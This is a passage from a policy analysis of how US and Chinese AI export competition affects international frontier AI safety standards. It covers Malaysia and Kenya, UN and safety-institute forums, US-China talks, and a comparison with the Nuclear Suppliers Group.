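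The trade agreement contains almost nothing about AI itself, and no frontier safety standard. Malaysia did agree not to make American companies hand over source code as a condition of doing business, which could matter to a regulator that wanted to look inside a model. But most tests for dangerous capabilities involve giving the model tasks and watching what it does, which requires access to the model more than to its code.

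Malaysia's national AI guidelines of September 2024 are voluntary. Their seven broad principles, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, resemble international principles more than American or Chinese law. By late 2025 the government was drafting a binding AI law. The trade agreement does not require that law to be weak, but the officials writing it will know that Malaysia's largest investors are American.

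Malaysia's compliance did not exempt it from later controls. It was one of the five countries that BIS singled out in the November 2026 rule, which applies regardless of any commitments a country has signed. Malaysian operators do not have the exemption open to their American-owned competitors, and they might reasonably ask what their government received in return for its cooperation.

### Kenya

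Kenya does not yet have a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States. In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, Munga (2026) proposes one like those the United States has signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Her article does not show that the two governments are negotiating it.

Munga argues that Washington is late. She identifies four African "swing states", Kenya, Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, where either American or Chinese technology could become established. China already leads in the continent's digital infrastructure. In 2024 it pledged $50 billion to Africa, including money for a digital technology center and twenty digital infrastructure projects by Chinese companies. She writes that the United States has no structured AI partnership with any part of Africa.

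Kenya's existing equipment supports her point. Huawei supplied the national data center at Konza, a planned technology city outside Nairobi, and the camera network that the phone company Safaricom built for the police. Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion plan in 2024 that included a geothermal-powered data center. China's position is more solid for now, because that plan would be easier to cancel than Huawei's equipment would be to replace.

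Kenya also has more than two possible partners. It has joined with Italy and India to spread AI applications in Africa, and the United Arab Emirates has announced a $1 billion fund for African AI. Some of these partners use American technology themselves, so choosing them would not fully free Kenya from American rules. An Emirati company, for example, would almost certainly have to check what BIS allows before offering Kenya a share of its Nvidia chips. But a government can negotiate better when it has several possible partners.

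Kenya's most relevant binding law, the Data Protection Act of 2019, closely follows the EU's data protection regulation and includes a right not to face certain decisions made entirely by a machine. It applies equally to a Chinese camera system and an American chatbot if they process Kenyans' personal data. But it was not written to address dangerous capabilities, and would be of little help against a model that could assist a cyberattack without using anyone's personal data. The government's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 sets out broader ambitions for infrastructure, data and local models, but it gives regulators no power to refuse a product.

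Neither supplier is publicly known to have punished Kenya for buying from the other. Kenya has had less to lose than Malaysia because it does not yet have many advanced American chips. The sort of deal Munga wants could change that. If American companies built large data centers in Kenya, the Commerce Department would have a strong interest in who else had equipment there, and it could attach conditions to the next licence over a Huawei contract that nobody in Washington noticed in 2019.

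A technology deal might also be Kenya's best chance to ask for help with safety. Japan's deal includes cooperation with CAISI, so Kenya could ask for training there or access to its test results, which would require little of the United States. Washington has not offered anything like this, and a Kenyan negotiator might well prefer to use the bargaining power to get chips.

### What buyers can combine

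Models are the easiest part to mix. Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Kenya can all download Qwen and run it on Nvidia processors, and no agreement described here forbids it. Cameras and phone networks are harder to replace once installed, but American officials have mostly accepted the existing Chinese ones. They have been much less tolerant of Chinese AI chips. Malaysia's officials disowned a Huawei project within a day, and G42 gave up Chinese suppliers in the hope of getting American processors. A buyer that wants a large number of advanced American chips will probably have to keep Huawei's out of the same data center.

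Countries can easily join both groupings while membership in each requires so little. Kazakhstan signed in Washington in June and in Shanghai in July. But it has minerals that the United States wants, and a government with nothing comparable to offer might get a less patient response. The draft letter suggests that the State Department would like to make dual membership harder, but no one can be sure it will do so until it forces a useful partner to choose.

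Buyers have kept more freedom over their domestic AI laws than over their hardware. Kazakhstan and Kenya borrowed mainly from the EU, which sells far less of the technology than the United States or China does. This is evidence against the idea that countries simply adopt the rules of whoever supplies their equipment. Governments can copy from a European statute for free and without approval from Nvidia or Huawei. When the United States has pressed buyers to change their rules, it has concentrated on export controls and a friendly climate for business. China has mostly told governments that the choice is theirs.

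This freedom would be harder to exercise if a buyer demanded something that took developers a lot of work. Suppose Kazakhstan required every frontier model to pass a test for dangerous capabilities before a ministry could use it. OpenAI or Alibaba might decide that a market of about 20 million people was not worth the effort, and the ministry would then have no model even though the law was sound. Developers would find the same rule much harder to ignore if all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, or WAICO's 38, adopted it.

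## What has happened to shared safety standards

To write a common testing rule, governments would first have to agree on a forum. The UN General Assembly offered one possible forum in August 2025, when it created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all 193 member states. The United States did not block the resolution, which passed by consensus, but it publicly opposed the initiative a month later.

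### The vote on the scientific panel

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a UN debate in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). In the same debate, China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for rules based on international consensus and condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", clearly meaning American export controls. The US government stayed away from the launch of the UN's AI governance dialogue the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

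When the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, the United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel along with China and Russia, Newsday reported. Ukraine abstained because of a Russian nominee, not because it opposed the panel. China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack equipment and skills, as a "core issue".

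Even with American support, the panel would not have produced a safety standard. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented a first report in July 2026. It made no policy recommendations because, according to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs thought they would politicize the evidence. The panel warned that methods for controlling AI agents are falling behind the agents' abilities. A government could use that finding to justify a test, but it would have to design the test itself.

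### What governments asked for in Geneva

The dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States had called the event an overreach in February but sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from Kratsios's office. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, she spoke mainly about adopting AI and wanted governments to involve industry in shaping standards.

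China's ambassador, Jia Guide, repeated his government's support for the UN as the main channel and asked for a focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). This principle was also an argument for buying Chinese products, since the countries most likely to feel coerced were those considering them. According to these summaries, neither Strickland nor Jia proposed a test for dangerous capabilities.

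Other governments were not pressing hard for shared safety standards. The organizers of the UN Global Dialogue spent six months consulting on priorities and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The published result doesn't show how close the rankings were, and the people who send submissions to the UN are not a random sample. But the governments' answer makes sense, because a minister whose country has hardly any data centers will worry about getting AI before worrying about what the most capable models might do.

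This helps explain why both suppliers' offers include so little about frontier safety. A supplier that provides chips, training or free models gives governments what they rank highest. If it insisted on a safety test, governments would have to accept delay or expense for something they ranked lower.

The dialogue did discuss how countries could accept each other's evidence. At a session on the second day, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the Costa Rican co-chair proposed "minimal viable interoperability". Countries would agree before the 2027 session on basic terms, comparable risk categories, and ways of reporting incidents and testing models in several languages. They would recognize each other's tests and certificates later. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said he and his colleagues had compared the G7's voluntary code for AI developers with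 a framework from Southeast Asia and found some gaps but many more similarities.

Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys, who had tried to get an AI model to match up different countries' rules, was less optimistic. Under an ISO standard, for example, he said transparency means that a company can explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it means that the company can produce logs and other evidence. A developer could do both, so the rules don't conflict. But a certificate for one would not satisfy the other, so a company that sells in forty countries has to pay for many certificates.

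In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that governments negotiate a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The dialogue's co-chairs found no agreement on one. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they listed four areas where views were beginning to converge: AI's promise for development, the need to close divides in infrastructure and skills, the protection of human rights, especially children's, and the need for cooperation. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027, the only further session they have authorized.

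### The network of safety institutes

The United States has cooperated much more in a smaller group. In November 2024 it helped found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which connects the public bodies that test advanced models. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom; China has never been a member.

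In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a shift in focus toward the science of testing, meant to build public trust and help people adopt AI. The change was unsurprising, since the American and British institutes had both already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name is also fairly accurate, because the network helps its members measure what a model can do but leaves each government to decide how much risk to accept.

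Its members have tested models together, including in a 2025 exercise on AI agents that covered cybersecurity. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first joint guide to good practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from AISI, Britain's institute. The guide is for outside testers and covers choosing what to measure, keeping results comparable, recording what happened, and "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that the test doesn't underestimate it.

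There is little point in recognizing another country's test unless the results are comparable. Suppose a laboratory in Tokyo gives a model one attempt at breaking into a computer system, while a laboratory in London gives the same model ten attempts and better tools. The London laboratory will probably rate the model as more dangerous. If both laboratories used the same method, a regulator in Seoul could use either result.

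The guide builds on a document from NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. American technical ideas are therefore spreading through an international body while Kratsios rejects global governance. Unlike the governance he rejects, the network has no power over anyone, so its members don't have to follow the guide, act on a bad result or accept one another's reports.

Admitting China would bring some practical difficulties as well as political ones. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but wants testers to withhold sensitive details, such as questions about chemical and biological weapons or ways to get around safeguards. Allies already have to be careful about sharing such material, and they would probably share much less of it with China, whose hackers and military are among their worries. But the members could still give Chinese testers the guide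 itself, which is public.

In 2024 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety group, called for an international network to keep testing for early signs of danger and to cover the main centers of frontier development. A network without China cannot cover all of those centers. Its members can test Chinese open-weight models after release, as the British and Americans did with Kimi K3, but they need the developer's agreement to test them earlier.

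### China's testing bodies and the July initiative

China has no single equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in early 2025, brings together existing universities and laboratories and represents them abroad. The Cyberspace Administration decides whether AI services may open to the public. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, develops benchmarks and tests models. A foreign institute that wanted to compare results would have to find out which of these bodies could speak for the government.

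In July 2026, CAICT launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems at a Geneva summit of the UN's telecommunications agency. Tanner and colleagues report that CAICT is asking organizations around the world to pool their testing abilities and benchmarks through the initiative. China and the United States both belong to the UN agency, so American organizations could participate there without joining WAICO.

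It is too early to say whether the initiative will bring standards together or divide them, because a call to pool resources could lead to either. If CAICT published its methods, ran the same tests as the institutes in Seoul and got similar results, foreign regulators would have a practical reason to trust Chinese laboratories. If it built separate benchmarks that only China's partners used, a developer might need two reports for the same model. So far nobody has announced that a member of the safety-institute network has accepted a CAICT test, or that CAICT has accepted a member's test.

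Chinese officials talk about some of the same dangers as Western officials. Sun (2026), who coordinates AI affairs at China's foreign ministry, noted in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* that some models can reportedly attack critical infrastructure, and called on countries to work together against misuse. He also pointed to China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that lists risks including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized disagreed about how seriously Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk. Some thought recent frontier models and American actions had begun to change minds in Beijing, while others thought it would take evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

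### One danger under three sets of rules

Countries can agree on a list of risks more easily than on what developers must do about them. For example, American, Chinese and European rules give developers quite different instructions for testing a model that might help someone grow a dangerous virus or break into a power company's computers.

| | United States (federal) | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
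| Who must test | Nobody; developers may offer early access | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What triggers the rule | A classified process for naming "covered frontier models" | The service's public reach; no published biological or cyber threshold | Presumed above 10^25 operations in training |
| Who judges the result | Security agencies, or CAISI under separate agreements | Cyberspace Administration of China | European Commission |

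The American order of June 2026 is the hardest to compare with the others, because officials decide in secret which models it covers. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing directly or explain what officials should do with a model during the 30 days, beyond deciding whether it is covered. The Treasury and two security agencies are in charge, while NIST has only a consultative role. CAISI does test models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it is unclear whether this work will be connected to the order. California's state law, SB 53, goes a little further by requiring large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but the developers largely choose their own thresholds.

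China's Interim Measures mainly address content, and a developer could satisfy their published terms without testing whether the model helps with virology. Chinese regulators may ask for such a test privately, but a foreign government can't rely on that because it can't see the request or the results.

Of the three, only the European Union makes testing for these dangers a general legal duty. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American AI Diffusion Rule. The developer must then evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, whether American, Chinese or European, and open-weight models are not exempt.

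The AI Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that developers, academics and civil society had all contributed to the code, according to Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026). The code lists biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks to assess. The 10^25 figure determines only which developers have to test. Europe has no fixed pass mark either, because the code lets each developer propose the level of risk at which it would hold back a model, though the Commission can object.

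In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, by 16 months. The duties for frontier models are separate, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

Under these rules, a careful developer could meet all three sets of requirements with one model by running the European tests, showing the results to CAISI, and passing the Chinese assessment of any service it offered in China. It might need different content filters in China, but the biological and cyber tests would not force it to break one law to obey another. The rules are unequal and in places secret, but they are compatible. No government has agreed in advance to accept another's results, but no regulator is publicly known to have rejected a sound frontier test because of where the laboratory was.

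The June 2026 licence for Anthropic's models came closest to causing a real conflict. It covered every foreign national, which would have included an inspector from Brussels. If the Commission had demanded access to Fable 5 under the AI Act, Anthropic would have needed American permission to comply. This never happened, because the licence ended a month before the Commission's powers began. But another letter like Lutnick's could cause the conflict immediately, even if American and European scientists agreed on every question in the test.

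### Disagreements about forums and about content

Washington and Beijing disagree most clearly over whether the UN, or any other international body, should have authority over AI. Kratsios repeated in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI could not bring a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

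His colleague Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, was less categorical. In June, he said that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Officials had not yet decided how far to go. Helberg's first two examples are very close to the danger Sun described in August. If an American and a Chinese engineer each wrote a test for attacks on a power grid, the two tests might be mostly the same.

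Much of the evidence of convergence is technical. The ISO/IEC 42001 standard describes how an organization should manage its AI systems, and companies can be certified under it in America, China or Europe. Participants in the July discussion noticed that the UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report, a separate scientific review led by Bengio, identify the same risks. They also saw the review's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk in Chinese AI law. California's lawmakers drew on the same review for SB 53.

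Scientists from several countries, including China, went further in the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came out of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories wanted governments to set early-warning thresholds. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to make a convincing case that the design was safe. Countries could organize this differently but should recognize each other's systems. The statement is a good outline of a frontier safety standard and shows that Chinese and Western experts can agree on one, but no government has to act on it.

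Some disagreements are about what the standards should cover. At the UN, Kratsios dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", and an official who believes that will see little need to test whether a model might escape human control. Chinese regulators include political speech in what they call AI safety or security, which no European or American government would accept in a shared test. A common standard would probably have to start with cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the American and Chinese governments both have an obvious interest in stopping terrorists and criminals.

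### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful AI models away from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). By September, the two governments were preparing their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*).

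When Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the announcement. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government the "AI Dialogue".

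An incident channel could be useful even if the two sides never agree on a standard. If an AI agent built in California started attacking hospitals in Chengdu, American officials could explain that it was an accident before anyone in Beijing mistook it for a military operation. Officials would use the channel only after something had gone wrong, while testing is meant to catch problems earlier. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

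Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. The agreement covers military use of AI, so it would not stop a company from releasing a model that could design a virus.

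The talks have not publicly produced a common test or threshold, or an agreement to accept each other's results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that leaders can endorse cooperation, but each side needs agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and carry out what the leaders agreed. Without them, a summit creates "a channel rather than a process". The United States has CAISI, which the June order sidelined, and China has several bodies with overlapping roles. Even so, the two governments have more official contact on AI than they did a year earlier, and it continued while BIS tightened its controls on Chinese access to chips.

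### Export competition or American opposition

CSIS makes the best case that exports caused the division. The Trump administration prefers to set standards in practice by spreading American technology, so it has little reason to negotiate them at the UN. Kratsios told the Security Council that he wanted American AI to become the global benchmark. On this view, his rejection of global rules was part of the export strategy. He also had to consider that China could use a UN forum to win support for rules that would restrict American companies.

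But US opposition is older and broader than the export program. The United States refused to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, five months before Trump's export order. It has also withdrawn from or cut funding for international bodies that have nothing to do with selling AI. The administration would probably have rejected the UN panel even if China had no AI to export, because its stated objections are about sovereignty, burdensome rules and foreign values. China has been absent from the safety-institute network since the Biden administration, so the export race of 2025 cannot have caused its absence.

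Buyers' behavior also counts against the export explanation. If American technology came with pressure to stay out of UN institutions, the members of Pax Silica should have avoided them. Australia, Israel and South Korea signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025 and joined a European statement welcoming the UN panel about two months later. El Salvador and Costa Rica joined Pax Silica at the same summit in late June 2026. El Salvador was co-chairing the Geneva dialogue less than two weeks later, and Costa Rica went on to lead the discussion on mutual recognition. None of these countries seems to have changed its position on international rules because of what it was buying or hoped to buy.

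American opposition therefore explains more of the division over forums than the export race does, but it doesn't fully explain why a shared standard is missing. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which expressed concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology but set no thresholds and created no duty to test. There was never a common frontier safety standard for the export race to split. Even if the United States had supported the UN from the start, negotiators would still have faced Chinese insistence on sovereignty and a large majority of governments more interested in getting AI than in testing it.

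Rules for AI agents may be a better test of whether standards will split, because both sides are still working them out. The safety-institute network plans to focus its next guidance on agents, and participants in the July discussion thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for them. An agent that books a flight or runs a factory has to work with other companies' systems, so incompatible rules would matter more for agents than for chatbots. If the network and CAICT produced different tests, and Malaysia had to choose between them to keep its American data centers, there would be much stronger evidence that the export race was causing the split.

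## Whether exporters could enforce safety standards

Even if the safety-institute network and China's testers agreed on a test for AI agents, no country would have to use it. An exporter could change that by selling chips, cloud services or model access only to countries that required the test. Neither the United States nor China has tried this. The closest precedent comes from the nuclear industry, where rival exporters faced a similar problem fifty years ago.

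### What a supplier needs

To enforce a safety rule abroad, a supplier has to sell something the buyer cannot easily replace and be willing to lose sales over the rule. It also needs a way to check whether the buyer is complying, and the buyer has to believe that the supplier would withdraw the technology after a breach.

Advanced American chips already give Washington some leverage over foreign buyers, as the security promises from the Gulf suggest. Washington probably also has the legal authority to require safety testing. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the export control law behind the AI Diffusion Rule outlasted the rule, so officials may be able to make testing a condition of a chip licence without a new act of Congress, though so far no administration has wanted to.

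Exporters can close cloud accounts quickly, but customers can replace them fairly easily. Chips are hard to replace, but a cutoff doesn't stop the ones customers already have.

The credibility of a threat also depends on the size of the punishment. Few governments would believe a threat to cut off a whole country over a late test report, but more might believe a threat to delay the country's next shipment.

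### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a buyer can choose between two suppliers. This is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Supplier A's technology is worth V_A to the buyer after paying for it, and supplier B's is worth V_B. A attaches a safety condition that costs the buyer c in money, delay or lost freedom, while B asks for nothing. The buyer accepts A's condition if

V_A − c ≥ V_B

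If V_A = 100 and V_B = 80, A can impose a cost of up to 20. If B then improves its product until V_B = 95, A can impose a cost of only up to 5, even though A's product is as good as before.

If both suppliers impose the same condition, the buyer can't avoid it by switching to B. The buyer therefore compares A's offer with V_0, the value of having no AI from either supplier, and accepts if 100 − c ≥ V_0. If V_0 is 30, the limit on c rises to 70, and improvements in B don't change it as long as A remains the better choice.

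V_0 is not zero, because the buyer may have a European model, its own model, or an open-weight model it has already downloaded to fall back on. But it may be low. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that responsible middle powers, countries with some international influence but less than a superpower, should not give up access to frontier AI, and that there is a decent chance they will need very good AI for at least some purposes.

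A buyer may also sign an agreement and then break it, since signing is easier than complying. Let c be the buyer's cost of complying, and let p be the chance that A both catches a cheating buyer and cuts it off. If the only penalty is having to use B instead, the buyer keeps its promise when c ≤ p × (V_A − V_B). With a gap of 20 between V_A and V_B and a one-in-four chance of punishment, A can enforce standards that cost the buyer up to 5. A can therefore enforce more demanding standards by improving its inspections, making its threat more believable, or offering a better product.

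The arithmetic leaves out several factors. A buyer may want the safety test anyway, in which case c is small or negative. A's other demands must also fit within the same 20 points. If Washington has already used 15 of them on guards, customer checks and tariff concessions, a safety condition can take up no more than 5. The values also change over time, because a buyer under pressure from A may spend years making B a better alternative. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* treats the risk of withdrawn licences and restricted access as a reason for middle powers to preserve a choice between the United States and China.

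The example also assumes that the suppliers don't react to each other. Suppose A's product is worth 100 to the buyer and B's is worth 95, and both suppliers impose a condition that lowers that value by 50. The buyer then gets 50 from A and 45 from B. If B quietly drops the condition, its offer is worth 95 and it wins the sale. Each supplier would prefer that the other keep the condition.

### Reactor sales in the 1970s

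Nuclear exporters fairly often relaxed safeguards to win sales. After the 1973 oil crisis, industrial countries wanted a share of the international nuclear market, and *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel* describes competing exporters undercutting safeguards and political restrictions. According to Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons program when suppliers form a cartel, and suppliers find it harder to cooperate when great powers compete more intensely.

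Without a cartel, a nuclear supplier known for strict rules risked losing contracts to a less strict one. When South Korea invited bids for nuclear power plants in the 1960s, five countries offered to sell. By the mid-1970s, France hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce the material for a bomb, to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea. Gheorghe reports that Brazil was seeking help with the full fuel cycle from five countries at once.

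In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. Canada had sold India the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). He then authorized secret talks among the main nuclear exporters. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

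France was reluctant to join. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, but Japan and West Germany were unlikely to take part without it. Kissinger persuaded France to join by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus. This meant the group could adopt only rules that its least willing member would accept.

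The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, published the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines in February 1978. A buyer had to promise not to use its imports for a nuclear explosion, accept IAEA safeguards on them, protect them physically, and pass the conditions on if it resold them. Suppliers were also expected to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The guidelines did not have the force of international law, and each government applied them through its own export controls (Strulak, 1993, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

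### South Korea's reprocessing plant

South Korea's attempt to buy nuclear technology shows how suppliers acting together can stop a sale. Its government feared that America would reduce its military presence in Asia, and from 1969 it wanted at least the option of building a nuclear bomb. It approached France for a reprocessing plant and Canada for heavy-water reactors. American officials first offered a shared regional reprocessing center instead, but the South Korean government saw a chance to play the suppliers off against each other.

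The United States then concentrated on the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to refuse the reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant. The United States also threatened to withhold funding for reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. By January 1976, Gheorghe writes, South Korea was showing signs of backing down.

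Washington made it harder for South Korea to refuse by removing the alternative supplier. It wanted the rule badly, the French plant was too large to deliver unnoticed, and South Korea had good reason to take the threat seriously. But South Korea also depended on American troops, so the case probably overstates what export terms can do by themselves. A government that buys American chips but relies on no particular country for its defense is in a very different position from South Korea in 1976.

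Gheorghe counts ten countries as having acquired nuclear weapons by 2014. Seven did so by 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one afterwards. The timing fits the cartel explanation, but ten cases are not many. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could also explain the slowdown, since it had come into force only a few years before the group began to meet.

### The long wait for full safeguards

Under the 1978 guidelines, inspectors could examine what a country had imported, but the country could still run an uninspected plant of its own. Full-scope safeguards would close this large gap by covering every nuclear site in the country. Canada began to require them in 1976, Australia and Sweden in 1977, and the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978. Japan waited until 1989 and Germany until 1990.

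The group as a whole did not require full-scope safeguards until 1992, and it did not meet for more than thirteen years after late 1977. Strulak, who chaired the 1992 meeting, blames commercial interest for the delay and says the Cold War had little to do with it. A supplier that demanded full-scope safeguards alone was, like supplier A, asking for something its rivals did not. The group agreed only after the Gulf War had revealed how much Iraq's nuclear program had bought abroad.

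Even then, suppliers did not have to apply the rule to contracts from before April 1992 or to exports essential for the safety of existing plants, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The group later made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

For AI, the encouraging part of this history is that both superpowers belonged to the nuclear suppliers' cartel from the beginning. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the superpowers competed to sell nuclear technology to developing countries while also signing arms control agreements. Neither wanted more countries to become nuclear powers, even its own friends. However, Gheorghe classes the years after 1975 as a period of mild rivalry and expects a cartel to be weak when rivalry is intense. The United States and China are now setting up a channel for AI incidents while fighting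 over chips, so it is hard to tell whether their rivalry is mild or intense.

### Why chips resemble reactors more than models do

A nuclear reprocessing plant is large and slow to build, and few countries could sell one. Advanced chips share some of these properties. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calculates that each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list had between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Chips also become outdated quickly, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier.

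AI models are harder to control than nuclear technology because they are easy to copy. Pakistan stayed outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its enrichment technology helped North Korea and Iran. That was serious, but the technology took years to spread and reached few buyers. A single developer outside a group of AI exporters that enforced safety standards could release dangerous model weights worldwide within hours.

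The nuclear suppliers were also able to restrict the most dangerous equipment, used for enrichment and reprocessing, while continuing to sell power reactors under inspection. A general AI model's dangerous abilities are much harder to separate from its useful ones, because the skill that finds a flaw in a hospital's software so that an engineer can repair it also helps an attacker.

Most frontier AI developers are in the exporting countries, whereas nuclear exporters wanted to stop buyers from building weapons. A condition on Kenya's chip purchases would do little about the risks of a model trained in California or Hangzhou, so the American and Chinese governments would have to regulate their own companies first. Export conditions would matter mainly for large training runs abroad, for models that foreigners retrain or run without safeguards, and for persuading other countries not to attract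 developers with lax rules.

### Proposals to make access depend on safety

Several researchers have proposed giving countries access to AI technology only if they regulate it. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack recommend that an international body certify whether each country's civilian AI rules meet a shared minimum. Certified countries could agree not to export specialized chips to uncertified ones or import products containing AI from them. The import ban would give buyers some power over suppliers, because an American or Chinese developer would lose foreign customers if its government's rules were too weak.

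In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a bargain led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undermining these commitments. Models without seriously dangerous capabilities would be left to national law. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

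Benefits are shared partly in exchange for accepting the rules. Poorer members could choose among subsidized access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training or cash. O'Keefe warns against handing over chips or weights that a government could keep after leaving. Hosted access is therefore attractive, though the events of June 2026 might lead a finance minister to prefer cash.

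Belfield would approach the same goal in four steps. First, governments would give each advanced chip a unique ID and register it, which would initially require reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Second, they would track each change of owner and audit at random. Third, later chips would have built-in security features. Fourth, members would withhold large numbers of advanced chips from countries that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety rules. The early steps would help against smuggling even if governments never agreed to the last one.

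*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments issue their own licenses but follow shared control lists and safety standards. Penalties would include fines, suspended export rights and the loss of firmware updates, which are more credible threats than a total cutoff. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests combining limits on computing power with checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud and what they may ask those systems to do. A country would find it harder to evade all of these controls at once.

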